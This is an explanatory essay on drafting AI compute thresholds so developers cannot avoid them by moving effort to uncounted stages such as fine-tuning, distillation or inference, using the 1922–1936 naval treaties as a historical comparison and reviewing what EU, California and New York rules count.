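# Drafting AI capability thresholds that developers cannot sidestep by shifting to uncounted methods

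## What AI thresholds measure and how effort moves around them

An AI threshold is a cutoff on a measured quantity that determines which AI models or developers a rule covers. Most thresholds that legislators have set so far measure computation, so a rule covers a model if its developer used more than a stated number of arithmetic operations to train it. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. Engineers write the totals as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros.

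Legislators care about what a model can do and what harm could follow, and computation is only a proxy for these. Developers can make a model more capable in ways that a given count leaves out, and a limit on one quantity tends to push effort toward the others. Naval powers, for example, turned to cruisers after the treaty of 1922 restricted battleships. Migration is this movement of effort from a limited quantity to one the rule does not limit, whether or not anyone intends to evade the rule.

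### How developers make a model, and where the computation goes

A language model consists of many numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure called the architecture. Training adjusts those numbers. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) define training compute as the total number of operations used in training. This differs from chip speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Ten thousand such chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations, and longer in practice, because no real training run keeps every chip at its rated speed.

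Pre-training comes first and has usually taken most of the computation. The developer collects a large body of text, largely from public sources, and has the model predict it piece by piece. After each batch of predictions, software measures the error, called the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Researchers have found that loss falls smoothly as developers increase computation, data and parameters together, a pattern called a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores then rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring and doubt that the underlying ability jumps. Even if they are right, a regulator who cares whether a model can complete a dangerous task still has to deal with sudden jumps in success.

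Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as examples of instructions followed well. Heim and Koessler estimated that it usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training and, leaving aside one small robotics model, no more than about 14% in any case they knew of. Partly for that reason, they advised regulators to count only pre-training compute.

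In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates human judgements, or an automatic check such as running a program's tests. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which is the same kind of work a finished model does when it answers a user.

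Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. The New York State Senate's printed version of the original RAISE Act bill defined it more narrowly, as supervised learning that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The student's training can use little computation because the computation-heavy learning took place when the teacher was trained. Developers also use models to write synthetic data, which is artificial training text for later models, and this too uses computation outside the training run that benefits from it.

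The last stage is use, when a finished model uses inference compute to produce each answer. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but serving hundreds of millions of users can take several orders of magnitude more compute than training did (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have also sold models that work through long chains of reasoning before they reply, so a developer can now get better answers by using more inference compute.

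The later stages can add substantial capability even though they use few resources. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Their breakdown of resources by stage also reflects 2024 practice. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues found that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, though they could not say by how much. Reasoning, synthetic data and self-play (a model learning by competing against itself) had blurred the line between training and use. Among the makers of reasoning models, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had published details of its training methods or of how it divided its computation.

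### Thresholds, triggers and caps

A compute threshold is a legal line set at a given amount of training compute. Its advantages are mostly practical. A developer can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud-computing company can check the amount without seeing how the model works. Compute also rises with spending, so small firms and universities mostly fall below the line.

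A capability threshold is a legal or voluntary line based on what tests show a model can do, such as give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. It is much more closely tied to the harm than a compute threshold is, but nobody can apply it until a model exists, and the result is only as good as the tests. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute first to pick out models that deserve attention, then using capability tests to help decide which safeguards each model needs.

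California's SB 53 sets a compute threshold but leaves developers to set capability thresholds, which are harder to measure. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer that exceeds the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

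Either kind of threshold can work as a trigger, above which duties such as testing or reporting apply, or as a cap, which nobody may cross. The distinction matters for migration because a developer that moves effort to something the rule does not count avoids those duties under a trigger but gains the forbidden capability under a cap.

Suppose a threshold is set at 10^26 FLOP and compliance costs $5 million. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could avoid the threshold by cutting its computation by a sixth. If the weaker model would bring in $20 million less, avoidance would cost four times what it saves, and the developer would do better to comply. Trimming the run would be worthwhile only for a developer whose plans put it barely over the threshold.

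Now suppose the same number is a cap, and the model at five times the limit would earn $1 billion more than the best model the rule allows. The developer could then justify spending almost $1 billion on uncounted methods that deliver the same ability, such as more reinforcement learning (if the rule counts only pre-training) or longer reasoning in use. That incentive is 200 times as large as the $5 million at stake under the trigger. The cap also gives every developer that wants to exceed the limit, by any amount, a reason to use uncounted methods.

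Developers can sometimes have more reason to evade a trigger than a cap. If crossing a trigger delayed release by three months, and each month cost $100 million in sales, a developer might redesign a model to stay below it. Close inspection and ruinous penalties, meanwhile, can make openly violating a cap not worth the risk. But penalties don't deter developers from using lawful methods that the drafters forgot to count, so a gap that is tolerable in a trigger can make a cap ineffective.

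### The lines in law

All the compute thresholds in the table below are triggers.

| Rule | Line | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Signed 30 October 2023 | Not in force; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Entered into force 1 August 2024; duties on general-purpose models began 2 August 2025 | In force, with the line unchanged; enforcement began 2 August 2026 |
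| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Enacted 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Signed December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |

President Biden's executive order set the first compute threshold to take legal effect. Developers above the threshold had to notify the government of their training plans, report how they protected their models' parameters from theft, and share the results of adversarial tests.

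The European threshold is ten times lower and carries heavier duties. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" (text as of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*). Its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission can also place a model in this class whatever its training compute. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 would cover older models that probably posed no systemic risk.

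Legislators amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this number. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Union published in July, changes nothing between Article 50 and Article 56. It mainly postponed duties on "high-risk" applications, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) confirms that it neither suspended nor deferred the duties on general-purpose models. Those duties began in August 2025 and their enforcement in August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since enforcement began, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

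US states have adopted the federal threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and in March 2026 she signed a version that closely follows California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It uses the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test as California's (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026). By November 2026, New York had opened registration for large developers, and its attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois is the third state with a law of this type (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Its law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audit provisions following a year later (DLA Piper, 2026).

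### Why effort moves

Effort moves to uncounted methods for three reasons: developers deliberately avoid the rule, they save costs in ways that happen to fall outside it, or technical progress makes the measure obsolete. Each cause calls for a different drafting remedy, but an outsider often cannot tell which is at work. The shift to reasoning models, for example, moved some of the growth in capability from training, which the laws count, to use, which they do not. Erben and colleagues treat this shift as a technical development and do not attribute it to regulation, but a strict cap on training compute would have given developers a strong reason to make the same shift deliberately.

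Deliberate avoidance means that a developer picks a design because it falls below the threshold. If a rule counted only the largest single training run, a developer could split a job of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP into two runs of 0.8 × 10^26 and merge the resulting models. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition creates an incentive to choose architectures that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. They expect new techniques to appear in less than a year, so adding more definitions is a weak answer. The better remedy is a broad rule under which computation counts unless the developer can justify leaving it out, and the regulator may designate a model that falls below the threshold, as the Commission can in Europe. Regulators also need ways to detect violations. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, and that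 employees have a protected way to report violations.

A developer can end up with a model below a threshold simply by trying to save money. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, finds it too expensive to serve to the public, and distils it into a student whose own training takes 2 × 10^25. The student costs far less per answer, which is reason enough to build it. Even if a 10^26 rule covers the teacher, it may not cover the student, which is the model people use. A clause against schemes "for the purpose of evasion" would fail here, because the company can truthfully show a commercial purpose. A definition works better if it ignores motive and counts what went into the model, for example by adding the teacher's computation to the student's. California and New York already count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in this way. Such a definition requires more measurement,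 however. Heim and Koessler objected that recounting each time would be impractical, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and the work often falls to other companies further down the supply chain.

As algorithms improve, training compute becomes a weaker indicator of capability, even when it is counted accurately. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, the same result takes one-sixteenth of the computation after three years, so a model that once needed 10^26 FLOP needs about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. Heim and Koessler do not consider this circumvention, since it happens gradually and to everyone. An anti-avoidance clause or a fuller count would not catch it, because the developer has not hidden or omitted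 anything.

When a threshold becomes obsolete, the remedy is to revise the number or measure something else. Whether the number should rise or fall depends on the threshold's purpose. If the threshold should catch every model above a fixed level of ability, it has to fall as algorithms improve. Erben and colleagues would rather use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. A threshold used that way can rise, both because society learns to cope with abilities that once looked dangerous and because a regulator can examine only so many models thoroughly.

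## How the naval treaties closed loopholes between 1922 and 1936

Between 1922 and 1936 the leading naval powers signed three treaties limiting warships. Because the limits were caps, a navy that wanted more strength had good reason to look for ship types the treaties left unrestricted. Navies exploited gaps in the first treaty, and the second closed several of them. They also exploited gaps in the second, and the third closed some of those that remained. The treaty texts and ship specifications are now public, so historians can match many of the clauses with the ships that followed.

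The table gives the main limits. France and Italy did not accept the 1930 totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which applied only to the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan.

| Ship type | Washington 1922 | London 1930 | London 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | National totals; 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns per ship | Pause in new building extended to the end of 1936 | No totals; 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns per ship, with 16 inches as a fallback |
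| Aircraft carriers | National totals, but only for ships above 10,000 tons; 27,000 tons per ship, with exceptions | Same totals, now including carriers of any size | No totals; 23,000 tons per ship |
| Cruisers | No totals; 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns per ship | Separate totals for ships with guns above 6.1 inches and for the rest | No totals; 8,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns per new ship |
| Submarines | No totals | 52,700 tons per country; 2,000 tons per ship, with exceptions | No totals; 2,000 tons per ship |
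| Surface warships of 600 tons or less | No totals | Exempt | No totals; advance notice for fast or torpedo-carrying ships above 100 tons |

### What the Washington treaty left open

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned large, expensive battleship fleets. California State College at Los Angeles Foundation's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, concluded that the wish to save money drove naval limitation at least as much as the wish for peace. The three powers met France and Italy in Washington, and all five signed a treaty on 6 February 1922.

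The treaty was strictest on capital ships, which meant battleships and battlecruisers. According to ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the United States and the British Empire could each replace their old capital ships up to a total of 525,000 tons. Japan's total was 315,000 tons, and France and Italy had 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, none of the five could start building a new capital ship until November 1931.

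The treaty also capped total carrier tonnage at 135,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy. But it defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers didn't count towards any total. It limited every other warship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not how many a country could build. These ships included cruisers, the medium-sized ships that scouted for the fleet and protected or attacked trade, and submarines, which were too small for the 10,000-ton limit to matter.

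The negotiators knew about the largest of these gaps. Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, had proposed limiting cruisers and destroyers in the same proportions as battleships. Britain answered that its empire required 450,000 tons of cruisers, against 300,000 for the United States and 250,000 for Japan, and the conference gave up on setting a total. Britain also wanted to abolish submarines, while France demanded 90,000 tons of them. The governments disagreed about the limits themselves, so better wording would not have closed either gap.

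### Cruisers and small carriers

Because the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, navies competed by making each ship as powerful as the limit allowed. A smaller cruiser would have been cheaper but would probably have lost to a rival's 10,000-ton ship, so soon no major navy wanted a cruiser below the legal maximum. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation*, attributes the design of the heavy cruiser almost entirely to the treaty. Designers wanted the most powerful ship that would still fall outside the rules for capital ships.

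A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on cruiser limits. By 1929, in Hall's account, Britain and the United States were close to a building race that would have pushed their cruiser fleets well above the totals they accepted a year later. Hall adds that these cruisers were of little use in the Second World War, which saw few of the gunnery duels navies had designed them for. The limit had shifted spending to cruisers and had also led navies to build worse ones than they might otherwise have chosen.

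Navies shifted effort into carriers by a route that the treaty explicitly allowed. For reasons of economy, Article IX let each party convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons each. The United States converted *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*. A U.S. Navy history site calls the encouragement to convert hulls a "perhaps unintended consequence" of the battleship limits. The drafters knew that parties might convert ships, but they may not have foreseen how valuable carriers would become. Hall points out that during the pause in battleship building, the carrier was the only type above 10,000 tons on which naval architects could work.

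Japan also tried to exploit the 10,000-ton minimum in the carrier definition. History of War's *Ryujo (aircraft carrier)* describes a plan for an 8,000-ton ship with 24 aircraft, small enough not to count toward Japan's carrier total. The navy then decided that 24 aircraft were too few to be effective. It added a second hangar, which raised the number to 48 (37 of them ready for use), but did not enlarge the hull. The resulting ship was lightly built and unstable.

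Japan laid down *Ryujo*'s keel in November 1929, having accepted a poor design to keep the ship small enough to be exempt from the limits on carriers. Five months later, the London treaty redefined carriers to include ships of any size, which ended the exemption. *Ryujo* entered service in 1933, and after about a year Japan had to remove some of its guns and add ballast and larger bulges, compartments along the sides that help keep a ship upright. By 1936 its standard displacement had reached about 10,400 tons, above even the old 10,000-ton threshold.

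### The London treaty of 1930

The new carrier definition was the simplest repair in the 1930 treaty. Article 3, as reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, defines a carrier as any surface warship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". Under this definition, a cruiser with a landing deck was still a cruiser, because carrying aircraft was not its exclusive purpose. A country could therefore have built a second carrier force out of its cruiser allowance, so Article 16 allowed landing decks on no more than a quarter of cruiser tonnage. Another clause barred guns above 6.1 inches from carriers of 10,000 tons or less, which stopped countries from building a heavy cruiser and calling it a small carrier.

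The treaty classed cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches as heavy and the rest as light. It allowed the United States up to 18 heavy cruisers totaling 180,000 tons, the British Commonwealth 15 totaling 146,800 tons, and Japan 12 totaling 108,400 tons. For light cruisers, it limited total tonnage but not the number of ships, and it set no separate size limit, so each could still be as large as 10,000 tons. Britain, which wanted many ships to patrol long trade routes, received the largest light-cruiser total, at 192,200 tons.

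The parties found one ambiguity after signing. Article 19 restricted what a country could build in each "category", and cruisers formed a single category with two sub-categories. A government might have argued that it could replace worn-out light cruisers with heavy ones. The US government wrote to Japan on 21 May 1930 and to Britain on 5 June, asking each to confirm that "category" also meant sub-category. Japan agreed within three days and Britain agreed on the day it was asked, which settled the point months before the treaty came into force in October.

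France and Italy had stayed out of the new totals, so Britain in particular could have been bound while its neighbours kept building. Article 21 let the three parties respond without leaving the treaty. It was an escalator clause, a provision that lets parties exceed a limit when a rival does. If building by an outside country materially affected a party's security, that party could raise its own tonnage after telling the others how much it would add and why. The others could then make proportionate increases in the same categories.

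### *Mogami* and the torpedo boats

Japan responded to the cruiser rules with the *Mogami* class. Navypedia, a warship reference site, reports that Japan calculated it could lawfully build 50,955 more tons of light cruisers before the end of 1936. The naval staff decided to build four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, which together used all but 55 tons of the allowance.

The first four became the *Mogami* class. Their designers started from plans for an improved heavy cruiser, which Japan had dropped when it signed the London treaty. They gave each ship fifteen 155-millimetre (6.1-inch) guns, the largest the treaty allowed on a light cruiser. They also designed the ships so that the navy could later replace the turrets with 8-inch ones, which it did after Japan left the treaties. The 1930 rule classified a cruiser by the guns it carried at the time, regardless of what guns it could take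 later. Japan had no room left in its allowance of twelve heavy cruisers, so the design gave it ships that counted as light cruisers but could be converted to heavy ones.

Article 8 exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less from the tonnage totals, whatever weapons they carried. Ships between 600 and 2,000 tons were exempt only if they were slow, lightly armed and without torpedoes. A torpedo boat therefore counted toward the totals only if it exceeded 600 tons. Japan built the *Chidori* class to fit the exemption, Italy the *Spica* class and France the *La Melpomène* class, and Britain built small *Kingfisher*-class sloops. Japan had an obvious motive, since its destroyer total was 105,500 tons, against 150,000 each for Britain and the United States.

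The exemption for support ships left another loophole. In April 1933 Japan laid down *Taigei*, a tender built to supply and repair submarines. The navy withdrew it for conversion in December 1941 and returned it to service in November 1942 as a light carrier, *Ryuho*, with at least 31 aircraft. Like the cruiser rule, the exemption depended on features already fitted, such as guns, armour and speed, and did not account for how a shipyard might later convert the hull.

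### How ships exceeded the limits unseen

All the tonnage limits relied on a shared way of weighing ships. A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight and so changes with its load. The treaties used standard displacement, which was the weight of the finished ship with its crew, guns, ammunition, food and drinking water aboard, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers.

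Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, explains that the obvious alternative definition of standard displacement would have included some fraction of the fuel and stores. The United States objected because its ships needed a lot of fuel to cross the Pacific, which would have left less weight for guns and armour. The agreed definition treated short-range and long-range navies alike, but it described a condition in which no ship ever sailed, and nobody could check a ship's standard displacement by looking at it.

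A cruiser 180 metres long and 19 metres wide might cover about 2,400 square metres of water. If it is 1,000 tons overweight, it floats about 40 centimetres deeper than it should. Filling its tanks with 2,000 tons of fuel lowers it by about 80 centimetres, so an observer on the quay who does not know how much fuel is aboard cannot tell an overweight ship from a compliant one. The dimensions that governments declared did not reveal a ship's weight either, because one hull can have a fuller shape than another of the same length, width and depth, and therefore weigh more.

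In the mid-1920s, Italy tried to keep its *Trento*-class cruisers within 10,000 tons, but its later *Zara* class exceeded 11,000. Naval Gazing considers Japan's *Mogami* class the worst breach of the tonnage limits.

No inspectors checked compliance with the treaties, and the California State College at Los Angeles Foundation found no sign that the negotiators had considered an inspection body. Governments relied on each other's good faith and on their naval attachés, the officers posted to their embassies. Attachés could count ships, which may be easier than counting AI models, but they had no way to weigh the ships.

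### The London treaty of 1936

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. At the next conference it demanded equality with the United States and Britain, and it walked out in January 1936 when they refused. Italy, under sanctions for invading Ethiopia, also declined to sign. The United States, France, Britain and most of the Dominions signed a third treaty on 25 March 1936. They would not accept limits on national totals without Japan, so they limited only the size and guns of each type of ship.

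Within that narrower aim, the drafting was more thorough than before. The new text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, barred the parties from building gun-armed warships between 8,000 and 17,500 tons until 1943. Article 6 barred new cruisers above 8,000 tons, Article 4 barred new capital ships below 17,500 tons, and any gun-armed warship above 10,000 tons was a capital ship by definition. A simple ceiling lets designers press for a slightly larger ship each time the parties renegotiate, but under this treaty the next lawful size above a cruiser was more than twice as large and would have cost far more.

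The band also ruled out ships like Germany's "pocket battleships". The Versailles treaty had limited Germany to 10,000 tons for such ships, and Germany had never signed the Washington treaty, so it built ships of nominally 10,000 tons with guns well above 8 inches. These fitted neither the cruiser class nor the normal idea of a battleship. The 1936 definitions classed such ships as capital ships, and they were below the minimum legal size for that class.

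The 1936 treaty also required countries to report new ships earlier. Under the 1930 treaty, a country had to report a new cruiser, destroyer or submarine within a month after laying its keel. In 1936 the parties agreed to send each other an annual building programme, followed by details of each ship at least four months before work on the keel began. These details included displacement, engine power, speed, the number and calibre of the guns, and the number of torpedo tubes. If a country made an important change to a design during that time, it had to wait another four months before starting the keel. Advance notice doesn't prohibit any design, but it reduces what a country gains from an unexpected one, because rivals can start responding before the ship exists.

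The escalator clauses were broader too. The 14-inch limit on battleship guns would rise to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers failed to accept it by 1 April 1937. If a country outside the treaty built a ship that broke the main limits, a party could announce that it would also depart from them, consult the others for three months and then do so. A party could also resume building 10,000-ton cruisers if another country's cruiser building threatened its security.

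Japan did not accept the 14-inch limit, so the fallback limit of 16 inches took effect. The United States had designed its *North Carolina*-class battleships to take either size of gun and fitted 16-inch ones. Britain kept 14-inch guns in the *King George V* class because a new design would have delayed the ships by 18 months. In 1938 the parties raised the limit on battleship size from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

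Even that was well below what Japan was building. Rumours of a giant Japanese battleship spread in May 1936, and the Japanese government promptly denied them. Japan laid down the first ship of the *Yamato* class in November 1937, and Hall puts the class at 66,000 tons. An escalator clause lets parties match a rival only as far as they know what the rival is doing, and Japan had refused to join even the exchange of information, forgoing details of other navies' plans to keep its own secret.

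Britain had more success in Europe, but had to make concessions. It signed agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union in July 1937 and with Poland and the Scandinavian states in 1938. Italy joined in December 1938. The Soviet government insisted on 16-inch guns for its battleships, an exemption for its Pacific fleet, and cruisers with 7.1-inch guns. Britain accepted most of this, partly because neither it nor Germany believed that Soviet yards could build such battleships soon.

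### The drafting devices

The carrier rules show the treaties moving away from definitions based on size. In 1922 a ship had to exceed 10,000 tons and have aircraft as its "specific and exclusive purpose" to count as a carrier. The 1930 treaty removed the size condition, and the 1936 treaty replaced "exclusive" with a test of whether builders had "designed or adapted" the ship primarily for aircraft. The later wording covers ships that also carry heavy guns and ships that a navy converts after completion. A test of purpose leaves more room for argument than a tonnage limit does, and the treaties set up no body to settle disputes. But nobody outside the shipyard could verify a ship's tonnage.

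A residual category covers whatever the named categories leave out, and its effect depends on whether it has limits. The 1922 treaty classed every warship above 10,000 tons as a capital ship unless it was a carrier, so a navy could not escape the limits by inventing a new kind of large warship. The residual category below 10,000 tons had almost no limits, and navies did most of their new building there. The 1930 treaty limited more of this lower range. It listed by name the minelayers, tenders and other special ships that each country could keep uncounted. Any additional ship built for the same purposes counted as a cruiser, destroyer or other combat type unless it met the conditions for exemption.

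Those conditions were a list of forbidden features. A support ship lost its exemption if it had any one of them, including torpedo tubes, armour plate or a design speed above 20 knots. To keep a ship exempt, its builder had to give up the features that made it useful in battle. The 600-ton exemption had no such list, and navies exploited it. The 1936 treaty dealt with this by lowering the threshold to 100 tons and withholding the lightest treatment from any larger ship that could launch torpedoes or exceed 20 knots. By then no limits on total tonnage remained, so a fast torpedo boat of 600 tons became subject to advance notice but not to any limit on numbers.

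Under the Washington treaty, no country could turn a ship marked for scrapping back into a warship, except for the permitted carriers. For each ship due for immediate disposal, the country that owned it had six months from the treaty's entry into force to remove the guns, the fire-control equipment, and either the side armour and conning tower or the engines. It had 18 months from the same date to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a target ship. Countries could not prepare merchant ships for heavy weapons in peacetime, beyond strengthening the decks for guns of up to 6 inches. They also could not sell or give warships to foreign navies, or build ships for countries outside the treaty if those ships exceeded its limits.

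These rules worked best when they required the destruction of equipment, because rebuilding a gutted battleship would be slow and conspicuous. They did much less about ships designed from the start to be altered later. The 1936 treaty came closest to covering the *Mogami* case, because it required countries to give four months' notice before any alteration that moved a ship into another category, but Japan was outside the treaty by then.

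### Rival readings of the record

Writers on arms control disagree about how much the treaties achieved. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) presents them as an example of how rivals can all benefit from limiting arms at sea. The California State study, also favourable, found that the 1930 treaty brought more than 70% of American, British and Japanese warships under control. It also found that countries generally kept the arms treaties they had negotiated freely, but far more often broke those imposed by victors, such as Versailles, even though these had much stricter inspection.

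The study's finding of high compliance is too generous, given the overweight Italian and Japanese cruisers. France also exceeded its allowance in 1935, when it began the battleship *Richelieu* with two other new battleships already under construction. Still, a cruiser like *Zara* was only about a tenth over its limit, and a navy could hide an extra thousand tons in a hull much more easily than an extra cruiser. Naval Gazing (2019) accepts that cheating was extensive but says it is unfair to call the treaties ineffective.

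Hall credits the Washington treaty with real reductions in battleships. He considers the 1930 treaty a partial success because it helped keep the British and American fleets close to their existing size until 1934. In his view, the 1936 limits changed nobody's behaviour, since they forbade only what the parties would not or could not have done anyway. He concludes that the system broke down because it was not comprehensive in either the countries or the technology it covered.

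Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes how opponents of nuclear arms control later made the harsher charge that the treaties left the United States unprepared for the Second World War. The evidence for this is weak, because until the mid-1930s the United States and Britain stayed below the treaty limits for many types of ship, mainly to save money and because they expected further reductions.

Hall notes that in 1930 Japan was the only power at or near its limits in every class of smaller warship. It therefore had the most to gain from uncounted tonnage, which helps explain why *Ryujo* and *Mogami* were both Japanese. It also had the most to gain from leaving. Under Article XXIII of the Washington treaty, any party could end the treaty for all five by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty ended for everyone at the end of 1936.

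Redrafting closed the small-carrier loophole in 1930 because Japan still wanted a treaty and accepted the new definition. By 1934 its leaders wanted a larger navy more than the savings from limiting it, and no definition could have kept them in the treaty. The 1930 changes may even have made leaving more attractive, since each closed loophole meant that staying would restrict Japan more.

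## The case for counting all training computation

In 1930 the naval powers closed the small-carrier loophole by counting carriers of every size. Drafters can similarly add up the operations from every stage that shapes a model, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, rather than counting only the largest training run. The sum is the model's cumulative compute. A developer then gains nothing by stopping pre-training just below the threshold and doing the rest of the work in a later stage.

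### Compute as the measure

Heim and Koessler make the fullest argument for using compute. One of their reasons is that a developer can estimate its compute before training starts, so a regulator can attach duties to the training itself, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft. A rule that depended on tests of the finished model would impose those duties too late.

Developers also find it hard to cut compute because using fewer operations with the same architecture and training algorithm produces a less capable model. Heim and Koessler contrast compute with the score on a particular benchmark, which a developer might be able to lower while leaving the model almost as capable overall.

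Large runs are expensive, which makes them hard to hide. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, renting the chips for 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, and for 10^25 about $7 million. The cloud company renting out the chips can also check the total number of operations from its own records, so a developer can prove compliance without revealing trade secrets.

Heim and Koessler want compute used only as a first filter, much as the EU's Digital Services Act singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users for closer scrutiny. They limit it to this role because each link between compute and risk is loose: more compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk.

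Besides the burden of recounting, Heim and Koessler have another reason for leaving out everything after pre-training. Scaling laws describe the effect of pre-training compute, so nobody has shown that an operation used for fine-tuning has the same effect. This is a good reason not to treat cumulative compute as a precise score, but a weaker reason to leave later stages out of a legal threshold, because developers could then move their effort to those stages without it being counted. Heim and Koessler also argue that later stages are too small to matter, but this has become less convincing. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on post-training, meaning everything after pre-training, and say they would probably not have expected this a year earlier.

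### What each law counts

President Biden's executive order applied to any model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found it unclear whether this quantity included fine-tuning. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions more fully, which could have resolved the question had the order stayed in force.

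Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act is broader, because it refers to the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training". Under the Act's preamble, published on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, this includes computation from activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The preamble lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples, so a developer cannot avoid the count by inventing a technique with a new name. But the words "prior to deployment", read literally, would let a developer release a model early and leave out any later training.

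The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this gap by treating everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, whether before or after release. A provider whose model starts below the threshold must keep tracking the model's total training computation throughout that life. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

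The Commission generally wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 pieces of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. If it merges several models or starts from an existing one, it must include the compute used to produce those models. It may leave out safety tests and failed experiments, since these improve the model only through what people learn from them, if at all.

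Two other exclusions matter more for migration. A developer need not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because nobody could reliably tell it from other public data. A company could therefore use 5 × 10^25 operations to generate a dataset, publish it and count none of that compute, although its rivals could then use the data too. The Commission also excludes the compute used to train the teacher in distillation. Running the teacher to produce private training data still counts, but this usually takes a small fraction of the compute used to train the teacher. The guidelines weaken this exclusion elsewhere by listing distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A provider's own distilled student might therefore be part of the teacher's lifecycle and inherit its duties, but the guidelines leave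 this unclear.

The Commission uses a different test when another company modifies a model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model if its own training uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is presumed to be in it too. The limit is a fraction because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more operations than training a small one on the same data. The Commission concedes that few modifications reach a third yet and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

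California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, counted fine-tuning much more narrowly. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning "a covered model" with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that fine-tuning therefore seems to have counted only if the starting model was already above the threshold. A developer could have started with a model just below it and fine-tuned as much as it liked. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for other reasons, including doubts about whether cost and computation were the right test.

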